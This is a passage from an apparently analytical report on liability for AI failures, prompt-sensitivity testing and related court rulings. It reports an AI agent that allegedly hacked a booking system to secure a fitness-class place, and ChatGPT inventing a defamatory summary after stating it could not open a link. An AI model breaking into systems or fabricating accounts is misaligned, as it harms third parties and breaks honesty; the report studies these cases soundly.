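If the developer is liable, it does invest. Let *q* be the probability that the risky action would cause harm, and *H* the size of that harm. An unchecked hallucination recommends the risky action half the time, so the developer's expected damages are

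*q* (1 − *ρ*) *H* / 2

Skilled checking by users can weaken a developer's reason to improve its system. Each unit of accuracy saves the developer *qH*/2 if the expert user doesn't check, but only (1 − *m*)*qH*/2 if the expert does. In one illustration, De Chiara and colleagues use *q* = 0.3, *H* = 20 and *m* = 0.8, so checking reduces the saving from 3 to 0.6.

In the model, making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads the expert to check and the checking is worth its cost. Once the technology is accurate enough, making the developer liable is always better. Most members of the public can't reliably spot a false medical answer, so for them *m* is close to zero and, under the model, there is little reason to leave the loss with them. But De Chiara and colleagues point out that when the user suffers all of the harm, having no liability rule has the same effect as making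 the user liable.

These results are theoretical, with no data behind them, and real developers also have commercial reasons to improve accuracy. If buyers could see how accurate a system was, even the rule that makes the expert liable would give both sides the right incentives. This is a good reason to publish reliability figures, because customers could then pay more for a model that works reliably with the way they write.

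### Blaming the nearest person

Who gets blamed for a failure can have little to do with costs or incentives. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person.

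During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which misled them because it stayed full.

Elish finds a similar problem in the certification of aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. People who blame prompts often apply the same kind of standard. If a model counts as working whenever some wording gets a right answer, only the user's wording can be at fault.

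Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, and a user who asks for the weather without naming a city has made one too. The idea of a moral crumple zone explains how people can blame the wrong person, but showing that this happened in a particular case takes evidence, such as the results of rerunning or paraphrasing the prompt.

In one of Elish's examples, the blame did reach the manufacturer. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had set off the fault by quickly entering an incorrect series of commands, but investigators traced the fault to the software. Elish notes that the investigators had months to work before the accidents became public. Like chatbot users, the technicians couldn't see that the system had malfunctioned, but hardly anyone spends months investigating one bad answer from a chatbot.

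### Designing for use errors

Makers of medical devices now have to plan for mistakes like the technicians'. The international standard IEC 62366 defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. The term doesn't imply blame, and it excludes deliberate abuse of the device. Manufacturers are expected to look for foreseeable use errors, reduce the risk through design, and test the device with people like its intended users. In its guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration likewise prefers better design to warnings or more training.

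An infusion pump, which delivers measured doses of a drug, has one job and a few controls, and it can reject a dose ten times higher than normal. A general-purpose chatbot accepts any text for any purpose, and Elish asks how anyone could certify "an unbounded system".

No developer can test every request, but developers can expect typing errors, messages from worried users and several phrasings of the same question, since these occur in every kind of use. The uses of a narrow product, such as a symptom checker, are much easier to predict, and its deployer can test it with the people who will use it.

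The comparison with medical devices is also too hard on users in one respect. Unlike mistyping a dose, asking a clear question in ordinary words isn't an error, even if another phrasing would have got a better answer.

Developers often rely on general disclaimers, which Berengueres and Sandell (2023) criticise in *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models* for shifting blame to users. They quote someone who compared such a disclaimer to a front-page notice in the New York Times saying that its content may be wrong and the newspaper isn't responsible. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a newspaper can check an article before publishing it, while a chatbot writes each answer on the spot. It supports thorough testing before release better than it supports expecting a company to check every answer.

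### What users owe

*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) divides responsibility for AI output among developers, institutions, users and society, according to the influence each has. Developers should build robust systems that give accurate information about their limits. Institutions that deploy the systems, such as hospitals, should provide training and make clear who is accountable. Society sets the laws and norms.

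Germani and Spitale give users five duties. Users should accept that their own assumptions may be wrong, ask the model to express uncertainty, ask for sources and verify them, avoid deceptive framing, and keep to tasks that suit the system.

The duty to avoid deceptive framing is easy to accept. Germani and Spitale compare asking for evidence that "climate lockdowns are necessary and inevitable" with asking for the range of views on climate-related travel limits. These different requests should get different answers, and users are responsible for asking for a one-sided case.

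Germani and Spitale's claim that users must elicit caution "through careful prompting" is harder to accept. They say this is necessary because models tend to give complete, confident answers even when the evidence is weak. Users would then have to correct a fault in the system. They would need to know about the fault and find words that correct it, but Meincke and colleagues found that the effect of a phrase on a particular question is hard to predict.

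Germani and Spitale say that when users lack knowledge of a subject, more of the burden of reliability should move to visible sources, ways of verifying answers, and better system design. No prompt can fully make up for biased training data or guarantee a true answer. They also reject the idea that skilled prompters are "clever wizards", because it encourages people to work on their prompts instead of gaining the knowledge they need to judge the answers.

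In one of Germani and Spitale's examples, a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works, the model misrepresents its references, and an institution uses the result without verifying it. They hold all three parties responsible but don't say how much each should pay if a patient is harmed. Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, can handle several defendants. In Posner's example, either a sober driver or sound tyres would have prevented a crash, and the victim would sue both the driver and the tyre maker. A court or a statute still has to set each defendant's share.

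### The case for leaving more with users

People may take less care if someone else always pays. Posner cites research suggesting that workers' compensation schemes may have increased injuries by making workers less careful, though he says it is unclear whether they had any systematic effect. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, an expert who can pass liability to the developer may skip worthwhile checks.

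This concern is serious when a professional uses the AI system and a client would suffer the harm. It is weaker for a patient with a sudden headache, who already has a strong reason to be careful because compensation would not undo a brain haemorrhage. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert checked the recommendation. That would restore the incentive to check, but it would cause too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability. The expert would also have to prove in court that the check took place.

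Developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a securities firm using such a model is far better placed than the developer to avoid breaking securities law, since it can have a dedicated compliance team. This argument is convincing for the rules of the user's own trade.

A developer can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the specific use that leads to it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a user in Australia who asked an AI agent to get them a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person. The developer could hardly have anticipated that request, but it had far more reason than the user to expect that an agent might break into a system to finish a task.

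Professionals may also have a duty to check their work, whatever tools they use. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have upheld this for decades. Elish objects that the pilot has kept all the responsibility while automation has taken over much of the control. A clear duty helps passengers and clients because they know whom to hold to account, but it doesn't settle whether a lawyer who compensates a client should be able to recover some of the money from a developer whose model gave different answers to equivalent questions.

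The last argument against holding companies liable is that they will refuse useful requests. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, argues that companies that fear juries and legal costs in libel cases will limit what their models produce, even when the models are reasonably designed.

Making developers fully liable for wrong answers can discourage them from providing useful ones. Suppose an answer is worth $10 to the user when it is right, costs the user $40 when it is wrong, and is right 95% of the time. On average, the user gains $7.50. But a fully liable developer that earns five cents from the answer would face $2 in expected damages, so it would do better to refuse. It could charge more, but then some people would lose access to a service that is now free. Limiting liability to failures that reasonable testing would have found would reduce this problem, but it would leave more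 losses with the people harmed.

### An allocation for each kind of failure

The arguments differ more on who should be liable for a failure than on who should prevent it. Under the allocation below, developers and deployers are responsible for what they can find by testing, and users are responsible for what they know. Professionals have more responsibility than the public because they can check more.

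| Failure | Who should prevent it | Who should bear the loss | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The user, for facts they know matter; the developer and deployer, by making the system ask about others | The user, if they knew the fact was needed; otherwise the developer and deployer | Whether users must also know to ask for uncertainty and sources |
| Impossible task | The developer and deployer, by having the system point out the limit | The developer and deployer, unless the user ignored a specific warning | Whether a general disclaimer is enough |
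| Wording effect | The developer, and the deployer for requests common in its product | The developer and deployer | Whether losses too small to be worth preventing should stay with victims or be spread through prices |
| Chance | The developer and deployer, with checks by professional users | The developer and deployer, shared with professionals who skipped a reasonable check | Whether full liability would cause careless use or too many refusals |
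| Interference by the system prompt | The deployer | The deployer | How much the developer owes if it recommended the harmful instruction |

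## How evaluations should test and report prompt sensitivity

If developers and deployers are responsible for failures that testing would have found, someone has to decide what counts as adequate testing. One score from one prompt is rarely enough, because the same set of answers can support opposite conclusions depending on how the evaluator summarises them. Anyone who designs an evaluation, or buys a system because of one, should first identify the decision the score has to support.

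### Choosing the statistic

To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, an evaluator should look for the wording that works best, because an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works. To find out how well a model will serve customers, the evaluator should average its results over the wordings that real customers use, giving common ones more weight. If every failure matters, the evaluator should report the success rate for the ordinary wording that performs worst, or pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts succeed.

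In this invented example, three models each search 100 pieces of code for a security flaw, and a company's programmers ask for the search in four ways.

| | Share of requests | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 60% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Wording 2 | 25% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Wording 3 | 10% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Wording 4 | 5% | 20% | 80% | 98% |
| Best wording | | 90% | 80% | **98%** |
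| Weighted average | | **85.5%** | 80% | 71.4% |
| Worst wording | | 20% | **80%** | 70% |

Model C should worry a government tester most, since one wording gets it to find nearly every flaw. Model A would serve the company best if the company's programmers check the results. If the company wants to approve code without anyone checking it, Model B is the best of the three because its success rate doesn't depend on who asks, though 80% is probably too low for that job.

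The table isn't enough to work out pass^4 for Model B. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of finding any given flaw, all four attempts succeed 41% of the time. If the model always finds 80 of the flaws and never finds the other 20, pass^4 is 80%. The evaluator can only tell these cases apart by running each prompt several times.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The term "worst case" can be confusing because, when the risk is misuse, the worst case for society is the model's best performance.

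### How many wordings to test

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, proposed a definition of a large enough sample of wordings and a way to estimate its size. A model has an average score over all the prompt variations that keep a benchmark's meaning, and a variance around that average. Nobody can run every variation, so the tester runs a random sample of *n*. Lior and colleagues call the evaluation reliable if both the average and the variance satisfy

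P(|value in the sample − true value| > ε) < δ

With the suggested values of 0.01 for ε and 0.1 for δ, the sample average should fall within one percentage point of the true average at least 90% of the time.

To estimate *n*, the number of prompt variations needed, the tester runs one fairly cheap model on many variations (100 in the paper's experiments) and treats the results as the truth. The tester then draws subsets of each size from those results and finds the smallest size at which 95% of the subsets come within ε of the full results, a slightly stricter criterion than the definition's. Every model then answers that many randomly chosen variations, and the tester reports the distribution of scores.

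This method can suggest too few variations for a very sensitive model, because a subset of 90 always resembles the set of 100 it came from. A rough formula for the average alone avoids the problem:

*n* ≈ (1.645 σ / ε)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score across wordings. Getting within one point 90% of the time takes 3 wordings if σ is 1 point, 25 if it is 3 points, and 68 if it is 5 points.

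Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which are all far behind today's models. On three benchmarks, the models' scores overlapped so much across prompt variations that often no model was clearly best, and a tester could have picked a prompt to suggest a particular ranking. The number of variations needed differed by model and by benchmark. The number needed for a smaller Llama model was a safe upper limit for the larger one, so testers may be able to use a cheaper model to plan an expensive evaluation.

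Some of that spread didn't come from wording. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the variations also changed the order of the answer options. GPT-4o ran at temperature 1, which made its answers more random than the other models'. On SimpleQA, each variation used a different random sample of 1,000 from about 4,000 questions. For a model that answers 40% correctly, the sampling alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, more than the one-point tolerance.

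### Testing for particular users

Lior and colleagues treat every variation as equally likely, but real users prefer some phrasings to others. Zhao therefore starts from the users. A benchmark score summarises results on selected tasks, whereas a reliability claim concerns how often a specified group of users will meet a specified failure in future. To support such a claim, the evaluator needs an operational profile, which gives the requests that the group makes and how often it makes each one. The evaluator also needs to know how those users phrase each request. Combining the two gives

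failure probability = Σ*d* P(*d*) Σ*x* K(*x* | *d*) *f*(*x*)

where P(*d*) is the share of all requests that ask for *d*, K(*x* | *d*) is the share of those that use wording *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the system fails on that wording.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on who uses them. Suppose programmers at another company use wording 4 from the invented table for 60% of their requests, wording 1 for 20%, and the other two for 10% each. Model A's average falls from 85.5% to 47%, and Model C's rises from 71.4% to 86.8%.

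The mix of tasks matters in the same way. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Users who asked the easier kind 80% of the time could expect about 84% of answers to be correct, compared with about 62% for users with the opposite mix.

A deployer can learn from its logs how customers phrase requests and how they edit them when they try again. But logs have gaps, because some groups make few requests and privacy rules limit what a company can keep. If it is uncertain how common each phrasing is, Zhao suggests estimating reliability under several plausible mixes of phrasings and using the most cautious result.

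Zhao also distinguishes tests used to find faults from acceptance tests, which help someone decide whether a system is good enough to use. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, whereas an examiner follows a set procedure meant to resemble ordinary driving. Many benchmarks are more like the instructor's exercises because they focus on difficult tasks.

An evaluator can use one test both to find faults and to estimate the overall failure rate by weighting the results by how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose 5% of customers write emotional messages, but these make up half of a 200-message test. The system fails on 20 of the 100 emotional messages and 2 of the 100 calm ones. The raw failure rate is 11%, but the rate across all customers is 2.9% (0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%). The evaluator should also report the 20% failure rate for customers who write emotional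 messages.

### How many trials to run

Suppose a buyer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails on fewer than 1% of requests. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.99*ⁿ*. That chance drops below 5% at *n* = 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

So 299 trials without a failure are enough. If one trial fails, the buyer needs 473 in total. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

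The trials have to be independent draws from the requests that users will make. A buyer can't take one question, write 299 paraphrases and count each one as a separate trial. If the model can answer the original question, it will probably get most of the paraphrases right, and the result is no evidence about any other question.

Thirty questions in ten wordings each make 300 trials, but the answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. If they always matched, the test would contain only 30 independent observations, and a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.3, the 300 trials would be equivalent to about 81 independent ones, and a perfect score would rule out rates above roughly 3.6%. Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent either.

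The most efficient acceptance test uses a few hundred different requests, each worded as the user sent it. This sample already includes natural variation in wording, so it needs no paraphrases. Paraphrases are still useful for finding out why a request failed.

Most systems will fail at least once, so the buyer usually has to compare a confidence limit with a threshold. Zhao gives an invented example of a company that will accept a customer-support chatbot for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the chatbot yet.

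Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give about those figures. If the rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need nearly 1,500 conversations to bring the upper limit below 2.5%.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, applied a similar rule to small models doing routine jobs for an AI agent, such as approving computer commands. They set each threshold in advance, based on what simpler software could achieve, and required the confidence limit of a model's score to clear it. None of the 16 combinations of task and Qwen model passed. They then added Llama models and three neutral paraphrases of each prompt, and all 112 combinations failed. A few scores crossed the threshold under one phrasing, but their confidence limits didn't. Most of these models were far below the thresholds, so the paraphrases were unlikely to change the result, but a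 model close to a threshold would need to be tested with more wordings.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted ideas from aviation and nuclear safety to AI agents. The Princeton University team tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They dropped another 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken.

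Each model attempted every task five times and received five paraphrases of each instruction. The researchers introduced tool errors, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to calculate 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

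If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. It also scores 1 if it fails every time, so a buyer has to read consistency alongside accuracy. Five runs are too few to measure consistency well. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2.

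Prompt robustness is the accuracy on paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original instructions, capped at 1. This ratio doesn't show changes that cancel out, so evaluators should also report how many individual results changed.

Prompt robustness varied substantially between models, but most handled tool errors and changed data formats well. The latest models were generally somewhat more robust to paraphrasing. Although accuracy rose over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks.

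Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability required of an agent should depend on how independently it works. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful if a person checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

### What official guidance recommends

The main US guidance is AI 800-2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial draft of voluntary practices. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network still cited that draft in July.

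*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures. In passages quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST acknowledges that changes in prompt format "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the statistical analysis may not account for. It treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

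The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how results change with the prompt. This would clearly help buyers, who can't judge reliability from a single run. It matters less for a test meant only to show whether a model can do something at all.

A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, offers a statistical method for estimating how well a model would do on questions beyond those in a benchmark. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method also shows how much of the variation in results comes from different sources, and an evaluator could extend it to include prompt wording as a source.

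The International Network gives more detailed advice on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. It tells evaluators to apply the same grading standard to every model, but to decide whether to use the same prompts based on the test's purpose. Results from a prompt that suits a model badly are poor evidence of what that model could do. For a customer-facing product, however, prompts should resemble real use. The Network also recommends running several trials per question, without specifying how many, and warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero.

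Evaluators who adjust their prompts should divide the questions into three separate sets. They use two to five questions to explore, typically 70–80% to tune their prompts, and the remaining 20–30%, unseen until then, to calculate the final result. The International Network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it doesn't come from a flaw in the test method, and externally valid if it holds in real-world conditions. A developer could easily reproduce a score from one polished prompt, but would find it hard to show that the score holds for customers who write differently.

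### What published results leave out

Buyers usually can't look up how much a system's results vary with wording. In 2025, Lior and colleagues observed that many evaluations reported results from one arbitrary prompt, often while admitting the practice was flawed. In 2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that agent benchmarks still typically gave one accuracy figure from one run. *Humanity's First Exam* ran each prompt six times on current models, but the related prompts in each family weren't paraphrases of one another. Buyers who need to know how wording affects results will generally have to ask the developer or measure the effect themselves.

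### Cost, tuning and flattering prompts

Testing many wordings multiplies the number of model calls. Lior and colleagues' evaluation of five models on three benchmarks cost about $700, including $420 for the model they used to estimate the number of variations. Most companies can afford that, but evaluations with long agent tasks or human graders can cost far more.

An evaluator with a fixed budget should generally add more requests before adding more wordings of each one. A smaller test can then separate the effect of wording from chance. For example, testing 50 requests in five wordings, with five runs per wording, takes 1,250 calls. The International Network also recommends a small trial run to find mistakes before the full test.

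If evaluators publish their paraphrases, developers may tune their models to handle those sentences without making them more reliable on others. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some wordings private and collecting new ones for each test. If a model does much better on the public set than on the private one, its public score is probably too high.

Evaluators can also choose prompts that favor one model, even by accident. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% with every wording, and a tester tries 20 wordings, each on 100 new questions. Chance alone would make the best result about 87.5% on average, and the worst about 72.5%. If the tester reports the model's best result but tests a rival with only one wording, the first model will usually appear better even when the two are equal.

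To estimate how models perform in ordinary use, evaluators should choose the prompt wordings before seeing any results, preferably at random from real requests, and use the same wordings for every model. When testing for a dangerous ability, they can instead tune a separate prompt for each model, but they should put the same effort into each one and report results on questions that weren't used for tuning.

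### A reporting checklist

An evaluation report should give:

1. The decision that the test supports, the users it covers, and any threshold the evaluator set in advance.
2. The exact model version, the company serving it, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the test date.
3. The source of the requests and wordings, how common each is among users, and how the evaluator checked that paraphrases kept their meaning.
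4. The numbers of separate requests, wordings per request and runs per wording.
5. The average success rate, weighted by real use, with a confidence interval that allows for related answers.
6. The success rate with the worst ordinary wording, and pass^k with the value of *k*.
7. The share of requests whose result changed with the wording, beside the share whose result changed when the evaluator reran the same prompt.
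8. For a best-wording score, the number of prompts the evaluator tried for each model and the result on new questions.
9. The grading method, how often it agreed with people, and how it counted refusals.
10. Results for groups of users who write differently, where the sample is large enough.
11. The changes to the model, the system prompt or the users that would require a new test.

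## How courts have treated the argument that the user's prompt was to blame

Companies have argued in court that the user's prompt produced the output, that users know they should check answers, and that the user misused the product. None of the rulings below decided whether the user should have worded a prompt differently. The closest are two copyright cases in Munich, where judges considered whether the prompt or the model had determined the output.

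### "The user produced the output"

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that were in its models' training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, or for the chorus and then the first verse. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five of the songs without searching the web. For another, "36 Grad", it gave the chorus word for word and then made up a verse.

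OpenAI argued that only the user makes such a copy, because the prompt starts the process and largely determines the output. It also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs by trying its prompts several times. GEMA had used some customised chatbots whose instructions described them as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. According to OpenAI, these instructions steered the model away from its neutral behaviour.

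On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht, or LG, München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The court said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this."

The full judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), explains why. In German law, the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about. The court decided who that was by asking who had control over the act, an idea borrowed from criminal law. OpenAI selected the lyrics as training data and designed, trained and ran the models. The prompts were simple and determined none of the content. The court held that a user doesn't become the copier merely by triggering the copying with a prompt.

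The court compared ChatGPT with an online service that records radio programmes. German courts treat the customer of such a service as the person making the recording, because the service only supplies the equipment. OpenAI had done much more than supply equipment, since its training shaped what the model could produce.

The court left room for control to pass to a user who provoked the output, but it found that simple prompts like GEMA's didn't provoke it. The judgment gives no general definition of provocation, but the court regarded GEMA's prompts as simple even though OpenAI had objected to the repeated attempts and the "expert" instructions.

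OpenAI also argued that it wasn't making the lyrics available to the public, because random elements meant that the output might differ from the original. The court replied that it was enough that users could call up the lyrics, and that the versions ChatGPT produced were still recognisable.

This is the closest courts have come to a test of responsibility for a prompt, because it depends on how much of the output the user specified. But it determines who made an unlawful copy, and it would fit poorly in a dispute about a wrong answer. GEMA's short, open prompts helped its case, whereas a company defending a wrong answer might complain that the user's prompt was too short and open. The Munich court had no reason to consider whether users have a duty to write fuller prompts.

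Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court found OpenAI had copied the lyrics both inside the model and in its answers. The finding about the model doesn't depend on prompts, so it would stand even if users were responsible for every output.

The judgment isn't final. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, which could reject the test or define provocation more precisely.

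### 176 identical prompts

In GEMA's second case, against the American music generator Suno, the prompts were harder to call simple. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the complete original lyrics of six songs, with the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They sent the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, and for each song GEMA presented the recording that showed the infringement most strikingly.

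Suno blamed GEMA for the results. It said GEMA had made 338 targeted attempts over several months, and argued that full lyrics largely determine a song's rhythm and the shape of its melody. It also said that this was neither the intended nor the normal use of the product, and that its terms of use prohibited it. GEMA replied that forum posts and social media showed many users entering songs' original lyrics.

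LG München I (2026) again ruled largely for GEMA on 31 July. The court called the prompts simple because they left the musical result open. Repeating them did not change that assessment, since GEMA had never changed the wording to steer the output. The court took the number of attempts to show only that the same prompt would not always produce exactly the same infringement.

That passage comes from the court's discussion of American copyright law. Suno had trained its model in the United States and argued that this was "fair use" under American law, so the German judges considered how that law would apply to the outputs. An American court might decide differently.

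The reasoning about repetition is sound, though. Sending an identical prompt again gives the user another draw from the same set of possible outputs, but no more control over what is in that set. Suppose that only one of the 176 attempts had produced a recognisable copy of "Atemlos". If 10,000 ordinary users each sent that prompt once, about 57 of them would get a copy. (GEMA said that other attempts had infringed too.)

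It was also fair for GEMA to choose the most striking output, because GEMA was trying to show that Suno's product could produce such copies. That would not have been a fair way to estimate how often it did so. A user who reran a medical question 176 times and presented only the worst answer would prove that the chatbot could give that answer, but not that it was likely to.

The Munich court's account of *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American case about training on books, includes a more natural example of provocation. Testers in that case used adversarial prompting, which is designed to draw training data out of a model, and still got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. The Munich judges didn't say whether adversarial prompting would shift responsibility to the user.

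The law firm CMS notes that the Suno judgment is not yet final either. In *GEMA v Suno* (2026), the law firm Bristows calls the judgment GEMA's second win in under a year against a generative AI provider.

### "Users know to check"

In January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's name and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) brought up an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, including luring customers into subscription traps and billing them after telephone calls that never took place. The AI had apparently mixed up the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first source cited didn't mention the publisher.

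The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February, by letter, by email and then through Google's online form. Eight days later a search still produced a similar summary. They asked a different chamber of the Munich Regional Court I for an injunction.

Google argued that it was only showing other people's information, so it should have to act only when someone reported an obvious violation. It said that sensible users could see from the links that the summary drew on other websites. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users generally know they must not trust AI-generated information without checking it.

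On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) rejected these arguments. It accepted that users might be able to check the links and might know they should. But a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused just because readers could have found out it was false. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read a headline without opening the paper. The AI Overview was likewise complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to look further.

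The judges also noted that if everyone had to treat the summaries as unreliable and open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. The same objection applies to general disclaimers on chatbots. A company can reasonably tell people to check important answers, but it can't promote the product as a way to avoid that work and then assume everyone has done it.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists three reasons the Munich court treated the summary as Google's own statement. The AI used its own words, and it made claims that appeared in none of the sources. The publishers would also have had nobody to sue if Google weren't responsible, because the linked websites had never made the accusations. The court added that Google could have compared the summary with those websites, and that only Google could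 influence how its AI worked.

The court said the dispute was about the answer the AI had composed, not the user's query or Google's autocomplete suggestion. The user had typed the loaded word "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), which could be seen as inviting an answer about a scam, but Google's own autocomplete had suggested that word after the publisher's name.

The order is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants without a full trial. The court refused a small part of what the publishers had asked for. German law allows this kind of injunction without fault, so the court didn't have to find that Google had been careless. The ruling therefore doesn't show whether the publishers could get damages, and it doesn't cover a user who loses money by relying on a wrong summary.

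### When a warning worked

An American court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case decided in Georgia in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had pasted passages from a real lawsuit into ChatGPT and got accurate summaries. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, which was true of that version. When Riehl persisted, it made up a summary and eventually accused the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation.

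Walters sued OpenAI and lost without a trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had said that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI's terms and the product warned of errors, and Riehl had seen it give false answers before. Riehl also had other material about the lawsuit he had asked ChatGPT about. He soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

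Walters would probably have lost even without the warnings, because the judge also ruled against him on other grounds. The judge found that he had not shown negligence by OpenAI, partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He had also suffered no loss for which the court could award damages.

The most important warning was unusually specific, since ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't do this particular task. The warning was correct, but ChatGPT answered anyway when he asked again, which is awkward for OpenAI. The judge was deciding whether Riehl believed a false statement about Walters, so the ruling doesn't settle whether this was acceptable behaviour for a product.

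The Georgia and Munich decisions differ on more than warnings. Walters, unlike the German publishers, had to prove fault. The Georgia court also knew who had read the false statement and that this person hadn't believed it, whereas anyone in Germany who searched for the publishers might have seen Google's summary.

### The customer who relied on the chatbot

In both of those cases, the false statement was about somebody other than the user, whereas *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a customer who had relied on the answer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount after the trip, and it refused Moffatt's claim.

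Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer contained a link to a page with the correct policy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It also rejected what it understood to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

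Moffatt won after asking an ordinary question and trusting the reply. The case supports holding a deployer to what its chatbot tells customers about the deployer's own business, but it is weak support for anything broader. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. An airline also knows its own refund rules, while the maker of a general chatbot doesn't know the terms of a user's lease or the cause of a user's headache.

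### "The user misused the product"

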